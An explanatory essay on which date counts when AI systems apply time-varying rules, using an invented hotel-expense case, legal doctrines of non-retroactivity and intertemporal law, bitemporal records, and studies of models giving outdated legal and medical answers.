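# Which date counts when an AI system applies rules that change over time

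## The dates that can decide how a rule applies

Laws, tax rates, benefit thresholds, style guides and company policies all change, and an older version often still matters after a newer one has replaced it. Anyone who applies such a rule has to choose which date's version to use. AI systems built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response) now do some of this work, such as answering legal questions, checking claims and filling in forms. They face the same choice as a human clerk, but they also have a training cutoff, the date at which the text they learned from ends.

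An invented case shows how much the answers can differ depending on which date counts. A firm reimburses hotel nights up to a cap. The cap is 100 until the end of 2023, 150 from January 2024 and 120 from July 2024. An employee pays 140 for a night in March 2024 and files the claim in August. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can look things up and take actions such as approving a payment, handles the claim. Its training data ends in 2023 and includes that year's policy but neither later change.

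The agent could arrive at three different payments. Under the March cap of 150, the employee gets the full 140. Under the current August cap of 120, the employee gets 20 less. Under the only cap in the model's training data, which is 100, the employee gets 40 less. The payments differ only because of the reference date, the date as of which someone reads a rule or tests a condition in a given case. A time-indexed rule is a rule whose content or application depends on a date, as the hotel cap does.

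Several dates can compete for that role or bear on it:

| Date | Meaning | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | When the conduct or fact under judgment took place | The night in March 2024 |
| Creation date | When someone made or first published a text, image, program or other work | August 2024, for the claim form |
| Depicted date | The period that a work shows or describes | March 2024, which the claim form describes |
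| Use date | When the AI system acts or someone uses its output | August 2024 |
| Effective date | When a version of a rule starts to apply | 1 January and 1 July 2024 |
| Training cutoff | The date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing | The end of 2023 |
| Supplied date | The current date that instructions or a tool give the model | August 2024, if anyone supplies it |

The creation date and the depicted date hardly matter for an expense claim, but they do matter for a novel written in 1960 about the 1850s. An AI system checking the novel's place names could apply the usage of the 1850s, of 1960 or of today. The expense claim can also have two use dates if the agent approves it in August and the accounts department pays it in September, after the cap has changed again.

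### A rule has dates of its own

The cap also has a history, since someone decides on a new figure, announces it, sets its start date and later replaces it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) sets out the full sequence for legislation: enactment, publication, often a waiting period before the text has legal effect, the period of validity, and an end through repeal, expiry, suspension or a declaration of invalidity. An amending law typically gives only the new wording, so a reader or a program has to apply every earlier change in order to recover the text as it stood on a past day.

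The date a rule enters into force can also differ from the date it starts to apply. *Temporal modelling and management of normative documents in XML format* (Grandi, Mandreoli and Tiberio, 2005) gives the example of an article that enters into force in 2002 but contains a sentence postponing its effect to 2003, so the old article still applies throughout 2002. Before euro cash arrived in January 2002, Italy and other countries issued rules in 2000 and 2001 that came into force early, with some provisions effective only from 2002. Lawmakers amended some of these rules several times in the meantime, so a few versions never applied to any case. A repealed rule can also continue to apply to a limited set of older cases.

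Sometimes the gap concerns which facts a rule covers. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) describes a tax law that is published and in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. The hotel policy has a similar gap, because "120 from July 2024" could cover nights stayed from July or claims filed from July. The employee gets 140 on the first reading and 120 on the second, and both are consistent with the effective date. A careful drafter would add a transitional rule, which specifies the version that governs cases spanning a change. Without one, many legal systems apply non-retroactivity, the principle that a new rule does not govern earlier events unless it says so.

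### Version, condition and today's date

"Which date counts?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is which version of the rule applies, and knowing every effective date does not settle it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) points out that a dispute that arises after a change in the law may still fall under the earlier law. A model therefore also has to identify the legally decisive event and determine whether it came before or after the change. In the hotel claim, that event could be the night of the stay or the filing. If it is the night, paying 100 because the model has no trace of the increase is an outdated-law error, and paying 120 because that is the newest figure is a newer-law error.

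Another relevant date is the one on which the agent tests the rule's conditions. Suppose every version of the policy adds 25 to the cap for staff with five years of service, and the employee reaches five years in May 2024. Even if the July version is known to apply, the cap is 120 if the agent tests length of service on the night of the stay, but 145 if it tests on the day of the claim, which lets the employee recover the full 140. Age limits raise the same problem when a birthday falls between a booking and a journey, or between an application and a decision.

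The last is the date the AI system takes to be today's. If the policy requires claims within six months of the stay, a claim made in August for a night in March is on time. But an agent that wrongly assumes it is still 2023 would conclude that the receipt is dated in the future.

Models handle some of these questions better than others. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of eight models on Chinese law, separates the dates that belong to a statute, such as its promulgation and period of force, from those that belong to a case, such as events and deadlines. Without its reasoning mode, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly counted the days between two events in a case 98% of the time. It correctly named the version of a statute in force on a given date only 60% of the time, and correctly judged whether a fixed deadline had extinguished a legal right 59% of the time. With reasoning mode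 on, it scored 69% on deadlines and 59% on versions. None of the eight models scored above 61% on versions. That task gives the model only a statute's name and a date, so a low score probably reflects missing facts more than poor reasoning about time.

### Why a model has a cutoff and no clock

During training, a program adjusts numbers inside the model until the model predicts the training text well. The numbers stop changing when training ends, so anything people publish later reaches the model only if someone puts it into the input or gives the model a way to look it up. A 2026 version of Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training cutoffs from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. In the hotel case, only the newer of these two models could have learned the 2024 caps during training.

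The cutoff is imprecise. Anthropic publishes both the date on which a model's training data ends and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which marks the end of the period that the model knows well. Coverage also varies by subject. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes it as solid on common topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones. One firm's hotel policy is so niche that, in reality, a model would probably not know any year's version of it. The rules a model has learned can also differ from those in force at the cutoff, because training text can include future rules. If the firm had announced the January increase in the autumn of 2023, the model might have learned the cap of 150 before it took effect.

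People use a model well after its cutoff. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 for both kinds of cutoff, 1 September 2026 for the release, and 1 September 2027 as the earliest retirement date. Even if Anthropic retires the model on that earliest date, people will still be using it fourteen months after its data ends.

Nothing inside the model measures those months. A language model does not run between messages, a state that *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) calls "temporal isolation". While the model is writing, the amount of text it has produced could in principle show roughly how much time has passed, if it writes at a steady speed, but it has no such measure while it waits. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that models without a supplied date tend to place the present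 near the end of their training data.

So somebody has to give the model the current date, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps supply the date there at the start of every conversation, but those prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model. A firm that builds an expense agent on the API has to write the date into the instructions or give the agent a tool that returns it.

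A date supplied once also becomes outdated. If the employee opens a conversation on 28 June and returns to it on 3 July, the cap has fallen from 150 to 120 in between, but the instructions at the top may still give the June date. The software around the model can deal with this by stamping every message with the time. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such stamps are enough. They built conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, varied the time that passed before the user's next question, and asked people whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. Without time stamps, the models, which included the Qwen3 family, did about as well as guessing. With time stamps, no model scored above 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The models were judged against people's preferences, a looser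 standard than a legally correct answer, but the result suggests that a model can be given the time and still use it poorly.

An agent that is given the date also needs to be given the current rule. If its instructions say only that it is August 2024, it cannot infer that the cap is now 120. Developers sometimes include such later facts in the instructions. In a system prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic included a notice about events after the training cutoff, adding that the model knows about them "only from this notice" and should check for newer information when it can search. For rules that change often, the more general remedy is dated retrieval, which looks up only the versions of a text that were valid on a chosen date.

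### When a rule was valid and when someone recorded it

Dated retrieval depends on a well-kept record, which needs two kinds of date. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines valid time as the time when a fact is true in the reality that the database models, and transaction time as the time during which the database holds the fact as current. Users normally enter valid times, which can be in the future and which users can correct. The system generates transaction times, and nobody can change past ones. A table that records both is called bitemporal.

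A variation on the hotel case shows why one kind is not enough. The cap of 150 takes effect on 1 January 2024, but a clerk forgets to enter it in the policy database until 10 April. This time, the employee submits the claim for the March night on 2 April. The agent looks up the cap for March, finds 100 and pays 100. In August an auditor reviews the payment and needs to know what the cap was on the night of the stay and what the database showed when the agent paid. The answers are 150 and 100. The firm owes the employee another 40, and the agent followed the database as it stood on the day of payment.

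If the database keeps only valid times, the clerk's correction overwrites the old entry. The auditor sees a cap of 150 for March and can't tell why the agent underpaid. If it keeps only recording times, the auditor sees that the figure changed on 10 April and may wrongly conclude that 100 was the correct cap for a night in March.

Grandi and colleagues describe a public official in the same position, who relies on an outdated text because nobody has yet entered an amendment. The date the amendment was recorded later shows that the official acted in good faith. Insurers routinely face the problem too. *Temporal Versioning* describes a health-insurance system that had to process each claim under the member's plan as it stood on the date of service, perhaps a year earlier, whereas most business systems apply today's values to today's orders. The system also had to keep incorrect values after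 they were corrected. If the record wrongly listed a patient's sex as male, the system might refuse a claim for birth control pills. The insurer then needed to correct the entry retroactively and keep the old value to explain the refusal.

Some tools for AI agents now accept both dates. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) specifies a look-up function for legal texts that accepts one date for validity, which someone still has to choose, and another for the state of the record. For the hotel policy, a request for March 2024 as recorded on 2 April would return 100. Without the second date, the function uses the present record, so the same request would return 150.

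### Four positions on the reference date

An agent, or the people who build it, can make that choice in four ways. The agent can apply the rule in force on the event date, which pays 140 in the original hotel case. It can apply the rule in force on the use date, which pays 120. If the question is about a text, an image or a program, it can apply the standards of the date the work was created or of the period it depicts. Or it can apply the rules in force at its training cutoff, which pays 100, and state that date in its answer.

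## The case for the date of the event

People can follow only the rules that exist when they act. On this view, an AI system that judges past conduct should apply the rules as they stood on the event date. In the hotel case, the employee could not have known in March that the firm would lower the cap in July. An agent that applies the lower cap penalizes the employee for exceeding a limit that did not yet exist.

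Under the principle lawyers call *tempus regit actum*, Latin for "time governs the act", a court applies the law in force at the time of the act, even if it decides the case years later, after the law has changed. Kryvoi and Matos (2021), in *Non-Retroactivity as a General Principle of Law*, trace the idea to Rome, where it applied in criminal and civil law by the end of the second century BC. Cicero argued that people should be able to rely on the law without the state interfering with their rights afterwards.

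The principle is strongest in criminal law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights rules out convicting people for conduct that was not a crime under national or international law at the time, or giving them a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. Section 1 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) allows punishment only if the law made an act criminal before the person committed it. For treaties, the principle is a presumption. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state in relation to earlier acts unless a different intention appears.

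The principle is weaker outside criminal law. After surveying national laws and international rulings, Kryvoi and Matos concluded that no general principle of international law forbids retroactive administrative law, which includes taxes and environmental regulation. Much of the routine work that firms and public offices might give to an AI agent is outside criminal law, where the event date is a default that lawmakers can override.

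### Notice, reliance and rules aimed at known people

One reason for the default is that people need notice of the rules that will be applied to them. The European Court of Human Rights (2024) explains in its guide to Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights that people must be able to find out which acts will make them criminally liable and what the penalty will be. They may need a lawyer's help to do so, but a lawyer can't advise them on a rule that hasn't been written yet.

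Reliance concerns people who knew the rule and planned around it, like an employee who books a room at 140 because the cap is 150. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that when people are confident about the legal consequences of their actions, this encourages both commercial and artistic work. He noted that US courts had applied the presumption against retroactive statutes most often to contracts and property, where people most need predictability.

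The third reason is that someone who writes a rule after the event can know exactly whom it will hurt. Stevens warned that legislators under political pressure might use retroactive laws to punish unpopular groups. In the hotel firm, a manager who sees a claim from a disliked colleague could lower the cap for past stays, knowing who would lose the money. A lower cap for future stays would affect whoever travels next, perhaps including the manager. The legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2023) reports that European human rights law similarly bars legislatures from intervening to influence how a court decides a dispute, except on compelling grounds of general interest.

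This third reason, unlike the first two, covers the many people who never read the rules that apply to them and would have acted the same way under any version. Phillips Letelier, a scholar of administrative law, argues that protecting individual planning does not fully explain the ban on retroactive rules. The danger of targeting helps to explain why even an employee who never looked up the cap should get the March figure.

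### How the US Supreme Court decided *Landgraf*

Barbara Landgraf worked at a plastic-bag plant in Texas from September 1984 to January 1986, and a co-worker repeatedly harassed her. She sued in 1989 under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work. The trial judge found that the harassment had happened but had not forced her to resign. At the time, Title VII offered only "equitable" relief, mainly back pay, so she received nothing.

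On 21 November 1991, while Landgraf's appeal was pending, a new Civil Rights Act became law. It let victims of intentional discrimination recover compensatory damages for their losses, and punitive damages in cases of malice or reckless indifference. If a victim sought such damages, either side could demand a jury. The Supreme Court had to decide whether these provisions applied to her case.

The 1991 Act did not specify whether it applied to earlier conduct. It was to "take effect upon enactment" unless it specifically provided otherwise, and Stevens held that an effective date alone does not show that a law reaches earlier conduct. A 1990 bill had expressly covered earlier cases, but the President vetoed it, citing its "unfair retroactivity rules" among other reasons, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The 1991 Act omitted the provision covering earlier cases. Landgraf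 pointed to two narrow provisions that expressly excluded some earlier cases or conduct, and argued that the rest of the Act must therefore include them. Stevens thought it unlikely that Congress would settle such a large question indirectly, through two minor clauses.

Earlier decisions seemed to conflict. Under one line of cases, a court applied the law in force on the day of its decision. Under another, it did not treat a statute as retroactive unless the wording required that. Stevens reconciled them with a test in two steps:

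1. Has Congress expressly stated which cases the statute covers? If so, the court follows that.
2. If not, would the statute take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or add duties to completed transactions? If it would do any of these, it does not apply without clear evidence that Congress wanted it to.

A statute is therefore not retroactive merely because a case began with earlier events. Stevens sorted several kinds of new rule on this basis:

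| New rule | Does it apply to a case about earlier conduct? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injunctions and other forward-looking orders | Yes | They control what people do from now on |
| Jurisdiction | Usually | It changes which court hears the case, and usually no one's rights |
| Procedure | Often | It governs the lawsuit and not the conduct in dispute |
| Jury trial under the 1991 Act | Yes for later trials, if it stood alone | It is procedural, but the Act ties it to the new damages |
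| Punitive damages | Not without an explicit command | They resemble criminal punishment |
| Compensatory damages | Not without clear intent | They add a burden to a past act |

Compensatory damages were a harder question, because harassment of this kind was already illegal in 1985 and the employer could hardly complain that it lacked notice. Stevens accepted that the fairness objections were weaker here. But he reasoned that the amount a firm might owe affects how it plans, and that the new right would add a significant new cost to conduct that was already over, so Landgraf lost. He also rejected the argument that covering old cases would serve the Act's purpose more fully, because statutes are compromises and a legislator may support a new remedy only for the future.

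The decision also means that rules from different dates can apply to one case. The hotel firm can reasonably require the employee to use the August claim form and approval procedure, while the March cap applies to the amount.

### When a later rule reaches back

Lawmakers can openly override the default. Stevens listed legitimate reasons for doing so, including responding to emergencies, correcting mistakes and stopping people from exploiting the interval just before a law passes. Requiring clear wording makes legislators consider the unfairness before they accept it.

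Taxes provide many examples of retroactive rules. Kryvoi and Matos describe a 3% French tax on digital services that the President signed on 24 July 2019 and that covered income from 1 January. They also examine an English case in which the courts upheld a retroactive tax provision. The courts relied on the public interest in stopping a small number of people from avoiding tax, on an explicit warning to the taxpayer that the scheme defeated the purpose of the existing rules, and on the taxpayer's aggressive attempt to undermine those rules. The last two factors fit the reasons for non-retroactivity well, since someone who has been warned has some notice and a weak claim to have relied on the old rules. Hungary's Constitutional Court, by contrast, rejected a retroactive 98% tax on severance payments as confiscatory.

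Some laws apply to past conduct because it already broke another rule. The War Crimes Act 1991 gave British courts power over crimes committed during the Second World War. Kryvoi and Matos do not count this as a departure from non-retroactivity, because international law already treated the acts as crimes. On that reasoning, "the rules as they then stood" include international law as well as national statutes.

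Clarifications are a trickier exception. The Roman emperor Justinian ordered that his interpretation of one law should apply to past cases as though it had been part of that law from the start. If a ruling only explains what an old text always meant, applying it to past events changes nothing that people could have relied on. But a legislator can call a real change a clarification, and people are then held to a rule they had no notice of.

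When a law is openly retroactive, what someone owes and whether they did wrong are also separate questions. France's digital tax was not yet in force in March 2019, but an AI agent calculating the tax on that month's income must include it because the law, once passed, applied from January. The same agent should not criticize an accountant for leaving the tax out of a report in March. To answer both questions correctly, the agent needs both kinds of date from a bitemporal record.

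### The later, milder penalty

In much of Europe, criminal courts apply the law from the date of the event unless the law has since become milder. If German law changes between a crime and the judgment, section 2 of the *Criminal Code* requires the court to apply the most lenient version. Canestrini Lex's *Italian statute of limitations vs EU principle of effective punishment* quotes a similar rule from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which a lighter penalty introduced after the offence applies.

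The European Court of Human Rights once held that the Convention gave offenders no right to a milder penalty introduced after their crime. It changed its position in 2009 in *Scoppola v Italy (No 2)*, citing a consensus that had gradually emerged in Europe and internationally. After Scoppola's crime, Italy passed a milder law that allowed a sentence of 30 years, but an appeal court sentenced him to life under a later amendment. The European court ruled in his favor, and his sentence returned to 30 years.

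Applying a later, milder penalty does not unfairly surprise anyone, but fair notice does not require it, because the offender knew or could have known about the harsher penalty and acted anyway. This exception therefore needs another reason, such as the view that a state should not impose a punishment it now considers excessive. German law normally excludes temporary laws from the exception and still applies them to acts committed while they were in force. Otherwise people could ignore a temporary ban in its final weeks and expect to escape punishment once it ended.

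Courts applying this exception must also decide which dates count. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Cesarano v. Italy* (2024), a prisoner wanted the same reduction to 30 years, which depended on choosing a shortened trial. By the time the Italian court admitted him to that procedure, the milder law was no longer in force. The European Court had to decide whether courts looking for the mildest law must always consider every version in force between the crime and the final conviction. It found that the prisoner could not legitimately have expected a different sentence under the law at the relevant time.

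In US federal cases, judges ordinarily use the penalties in force at the time of the offence, so later reductions help only future offenders, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hewitt v. United States* (2025). Congress made an exception in the First Step Act of 2018, which cut some mandatory sentences for gun offences from 25 years to five. The lower penalties also covered earlier offences if "a sentence for the offense has not been imposed" by the date of enactment.

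Three bank robbers had been sentenced before that date, but a court later cancelled their sentences and had to impose new ones. Under the old law each man got at least 130 years, including 105 for the gun counts. Those 105 years match one five-year term and four 25-year terms. At five years each, the same five counts would carry a minimum of 25 years. Congress had named the imposing of a sentence as the deciding event, but the justices of the US Supreme Court disagreed about whether a cancelled sentence counted as "imposed". The Court held by five votes to four that it did not, so the lower penalties applied.

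### Choosing the event

Suppose a warehouse limits the load on each shelf to 1,000 kg until the end of 2021, 800 kg from January 2022 and 600 kg from January 2024. A supervisor keeps 900 kg on one shelf from October 2021 to March 2022. The strain weakens the shelf, which collapses in May 2024 under a lighter load.

The overloading lasts for six months, so it has no single date. The most natural solution is to test each period against the limit in force at the time. The supervisor complied from October to December but broke the rule from January to March, and had the chance to remove 100 kg when the limit fell.

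Penalties are harder to divide between old and new rules. If the penalty for an offence changes while someone is still committing it, Germany's *Criminal Code* applies the law in force when the act ends. An offender who continues after an increase has notice of the heavier penalty and can stop. But the heavier penalty then covers the whole offence, including the part committed before the increase, which fits poorly with the principle that people are judged only by the rules in force when they acted.

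South Korea's Constitutional Court made a similar distinction between finished and unfinished events when it reviewed a law on polluted soil. According to Kryvoi and Matos, the court allowed new rules for matters still in progress if legislators weighed the public interest against people's legitimate expectations, but it required exceptional circumstances for matters already finished. Contracts that continue after a change in the law raise the same difficulty. China's transitional rules for its Civil Code split some of these contracts at the date of the change, applying the old law before that date and the new law from then on.

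The collapse is a case of delayed harm. German criminal law dates an offence to the time when the person acted, not the time of the result, so the 600 kg limit in May 2024 would have no bearing on the supervisor's conduct. An agent that started from the accident report could easily apply the rules from the report's date and wrongly find a breach in all six months. German law dates a failure to act to the time when the person had a duty to act, so the agent should judge a compulsory inspection skipped in 2023 by the 2023 rules.

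Delayed harm also raises the question of who pays for it. In a dispute over environmental damage in Ecuador, an international tribunal held that the oil company Perenco had to meet only the legal standards that applied when it acted. American courts, by contrast, applied a 1980 law on hazardous waste sites to make companies pay to clean up waste from before the law. Kryvoi and Matos report that the law's wording was not explicit on this point, and that the courts relied on its history and purpose and treated the payments as restitution rather than punishment. That distinction would not be enough for a court following *Landgraf*, in which Stevens found that compensation also adds a burden to past conduct. The clean-up rulings show that the event date can carry much less weight when the harm remains and someone has to pay for it.

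A case can also involve several events whose dates could count. In *Martin v. Hadix*, Justice Antonin Scalia (1999) considered a new limit on the fees that courts could award to lawyers in prisoners' lawsuits. He agreed that the limit should not apply retroactively, but asked "retroactive in reference to what?" He listed five possible events: the alleged violation of the prisoner's rights, the lawyer's decision to take the case, the filing of the suit, the legal work and the award of fees.

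Scalia proposed asking which activity the rule was meant to regulate, rather than which choice would upset people's expectations, because all five choices would do so to some degree. The fee rules were meant to give lawyers an incentive to do the work, so hours worked before the change should be paid at the old rate and later hours at the new one. The dissenting justices preferred the date when the lawyer took the case, but Scalia replied that lawyers can't bill merely for taking a case.

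His method helps with the hotel claim, but it still requires judgment. Suppose the employee booked the March room in December 2023, when the cap was still 100. If the cap is meant to influence which rooms employees choose, the decisive event is the booking, and the firm should pay 100. If it is meant to reflect hotel prices at the time of travel, the decisive event is the stay, and the firm should pay 140. Both answers use the event date, so a developer who tells an agent only to "apply the rule in force at the time of the event" has not settled the claim.

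### Auditing old records

Before an AI agent auditing the warehouse in 2026 reports a breach, it must identify the decisive event, find out when it happened, and retrieve the version of the rule in force at that time. Otherwise it may apply a newer law to an older event, an error researchers have measured in models judging old cases.

The rule's wording or purpose should determine which event counts, since the most prominent date in a file may belong to something else, such as an accident, a complaint or the scanning of a document. If the conduct continued over time, the agent needs both a start and an end date. It may also need the time zone if the event happened close to a change in the rules, because lawyers generally use local time where the act took place. A computer log kept in Coordinated Universal Time would date something done in New York at 8 p.m. on 31 December to 1 January, which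 would put it under the next year's rule.

The agent can usually establish a breach from the version of the rule in force on the day of the event, but it also has to check whether a later rule expressly applies retroactively. If it is estimating a criminal penalty in a country that follows the milder-penalty rule, it may need every version in force between the act and the final judgment.

The event date governs judgments about past conduct, but not decisions about what to do next. Under *Landgraf*, courts may apply new law to forward-looking orders, and under Germany's *Criminal Code*, they normally apply the law at the time of decision to measures of reform and prevention. The warehouse audit should work the same way. If a shelf has held 700 kg since 2023, the person who loaded it complied with the 800 kg limit at the time, but the agent should tell the warehouse to remove 100 kg now.

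## The case for the date of use or decision

The load was within the limit in 2023, but the warehouse has to remove 100 kg now because an overloaded shelf could collapse. An AI system's output likewise helps or harms people only after the system produces it, so the rule in force on the use date is the natural one to apply to decisions about what to do next.

The case is strongest when someone replaced the old rule because it was mistaken or harmful. Suppose the warehouse cut its limit from 800 kg to 600 kg after tests in which shelves bent at 700 kg. An agent that plans this week's loading by the 800 kg limit repeats a mistake the warehouse has already corrected. People who relied on the old limit in good faith may deserve protection from blame, but that is no reason to keep loading shelves to 800 kg.

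However, many rule changes don't correct a mistake. If the hotel firm lowered its cap from 150 to 120 to save money, 150 was still a good cap for March, and the new figure is no reason to pay less for a night that is already over. The case for the use date is strongest when the new version reflects better knowledge of a danger that still exists, and weakest when it only shifts a past cost from one party to another.

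### New rules for unfinished business

Lawyers distinguish retroactive application from immediate application, in which a new rule governs what happens from its effective date, even in situations that began earlier. For example, a new speed limit applies to drivers already on the road when it takes effect.

Courts often apply new procedural rules to pending cases in this way, as *Landgraf* allows. But a procedural rule can also take away a right. Suppose the hotel firm shortens its deadline for claims from six months to three on 1 July 2024. For a stay on 10 March, the new deadline would have passed on 10 June, before the change took effect. If the agent applies the new deadline at once, it rejects a claim on 1 July that the employee could still have filed on 30 June. The firm can avoid this by counting the three months from 1 July for older stays, without extending anyone's original deadline.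 The employee then has until 10 September, as before.

Courts can also apply present standards to an old text that nobody has amended. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether birching a 15-year-old on the Isle of Man was degrading punishment under a convention from 1950. The court called the Convention "a living instrument", read it in the light of present-day conditions and found a violation. An AI system applying such a text needs both the original wording and the current rulings on what it covers. This approach is easier to justify against a government than against a defendant, who could be punished under a meaning that no court had adopted at the time of the act.

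### The Island of Palmas

The best-known legal argument for taking later law into account comes from a dispute over a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Spanish explorers probably saw the island in the 16th century. Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in the 1898 Treaty of Paris, and the United States claimed that the island was included. The Netherlands also claimed it, arguing that it had long exercised authority there. Max Huber decided the case in 1928 as sole arbitrator at the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

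Both governments accepted that the law in force at the time of an act governs it, so Huber assessed Spain's discovery under 16th-century law. He assumed, in favor of the United States, that seeing an island was then enough to acquire sovereignty over it.

He then separated the creation of a right from its continued existence. The law at the time of the discovery determined whether Spain had acquired the island, but keeping it depended on the law as it developed. By the 19th century, international law required effective occupation, and the United States could show no Spanish act of occupation. If discovery had given Spain only a provisional claim, Spain had to complete it by occupying the island within a reasonable time, and an incomplete claim could not prevail over another state's continuous and peaceful exercise of authority. Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands.

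The award only partly supports the use date. Huber asked whether Spain still had sovereignty when the Treaty of Paris was concluded and took effect, rather than applying the law of 1928, because Spain could transfer only what it had at that time. His reasoning supports testing a continuing right against newer law, but not judging every old event by the law on the day of the decision.

Even the narrower principle is disputed. Wheatley (2020), in *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intertemporal Law*, reports that international lawyers generally accept Huber's rule about the creation of rights but disagree about his rule on their continued existence. Hersch Lauterpacht considered this second rule a clear departure from what other international lawyers had written, and Rosalyn Higgins thought Huber meant it only for territory. Huber never explained exactly how Spain lost a title that he had assumed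 to be valid. Wheatley defends the principle in a limited form, under which new rules can set conditions for continuing to enjoy an old right. Similarly, a new law could require everyone who already holds a valid driving license to pass an eye test to keep driving.

Wheatley adds that the date of a decision can affect what a court concludes about the law of the past. Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, and later argued that lawyers at the time would not have recognized a right of peoples to self-determination. In 2019 the International Court of Justice found that the separation had been unlawful at the time, relying partly on a 1970 United Nations declaration to confirm that the right already existed. Wheatley thinks the court was correct to use hindsight, although he accepts that Britain's lawyers could not have predicted the declaration. International custom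 is especially open to such findings because courts infer it from the practice and beliefs of states, and evidence of these can accumulate after the event.

### One contract under two Chinese laws

China's Civil Code replaced several statutes, including the Contract Law, on 1 January 2021. Three days earlier, the Supreme People's Court issued transitional rules for judges. As Conventus Law (2021) summarizes them, the law in force when a legal fact occurred governs that fact (Article 1(2)), but the Code applies if the fact continues past the effective date. Under Article 20 of the rules, if a contract was made before the Code took effect and performed partly afterwards, the old law governs disputes about the earlier performance and the Code governs disputes about the later performance.

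Suppose a factory signs a contract in June 2020 for monthly deliveries of parts until June 2021. The October 2020 delivery is faulty and the March 2021 delivery never arrives. The factory sues in 2022.

| Issue | Date of the relevant fact | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the parties made a contract | June 2020 | Contract Law, under Article 1(2) |
| The faulty delivery | October 2020 | Contract Law, under Articles 1(2) and 20 |
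| The missing delivery | March 2021 | Civil Code, under Article 20 |

An agent that used only the date of signing would apply the Contract Law to all three issues, and one that used only the date of the lawsuit would apply the Code to all three. Each would apply the wrong law to at least one delivery. Law.asia's *Contract interpretation* cites Articles 1 and 20 as the basis for still applying the repealed Contract Law to acts before 2021, so an agent cannot safely discard a statute on the day it is repealed.

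A delivery due on 20 December 2020 that arrives on 15 January 2021 is harder to assign to one law. The supplier broke the contract under the old law and was still in breach when the Code took effect. The general rule for continuing facts points to the Code, while Article 20 suggests treating performance in December and January separately. If the two approaches lead to different results, an agent should show both to a lawyer.

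The court had used a similar method in 1999, when the Contract Law was new. In the version at Lexis China, the law at the time of signing governed earlier contracts, and the new law applied where no older provision existed. Lehman Law reproduces a provision that applied the new chapter on performance to contracts carried out after the change. It also reproduces an exception under which courts were to treat contracts as valid if they were void under the old law but valid under the new one. The newer law applied there, as a later, milder penalty does, because it removed an obstacle that lawmakers no longer thought necessary, though it could still disappoint a party who hoped to escape the contract.

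### Medical advice

Medicine offers a clearer case for the use date than contracts do. A patient who asks about treatment today needs the best evidence available today. For example, a 2011 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, looked at long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. It found that larger and better studies were needed to tell whether the drugs prevented further infections. The 2019 update concluded that they may reduce the risk, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against increased bacterial resistance. A parent asking now needs the 2019 conclusion, although someone judging whether a doctor prescribed reasonably in 2015 needs the one from 2011.

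*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tests how well models keep up with such changes. The researchers collected Cochrane abstracts published from 2000 to January 2024 and used a language model to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the 512 whose verdict had changed form a test called MedChangeQA. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked every verdict in the test and corrected any errors.

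The researchers gave eight models only the questions, with no documents to consult. The models chose the outdated verdict between 32.0% (OLMo 2 13B) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time, with GPT-4o at 39.4%. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts better than the new ones on F1, a score that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Llama 3.3 70B did clearly better on the new verdicts, scoring 34.1 against 26.7 on the old ones.

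These figures are weaker evidence of outdated memory than they appear, because random guessing among three possible verdicts would select the outdated one about 33% of the time, which is close to the models' results. The researchers' other findings make outdated memory a more plausible explanation. Models often cited old reviews when explaining their answers, and OLMo's public training text mentioned older reviews more often than newer ones, which have had less time to spread across the web. The training cutoff can't explain most of the errors, because all the models had data into 2023 and Cochrane had published the great majority of the new verdicts before then.

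A newer test makes it easier to tell an outdated answer from a guess. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues compared successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organizations and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question has one option from the current guideline, one from an older guideline, two plausible options that match neither, and "I don't know".

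| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either wrong option that matches neither guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.63% | 27.14% | 15.63% |

The remaining answers were invalid or "I don't know", which GPT-4o chose 36.67% of the time. GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about five times as often as the two unrelated options combined. If it had been guessing among the wrong answers, it would have chosen the unrelated options more often, so many of its errors probably came from learning the old guidelines. Accuracy also fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. A model can therefore give outdated advice about a change that happened well before its cutoff.

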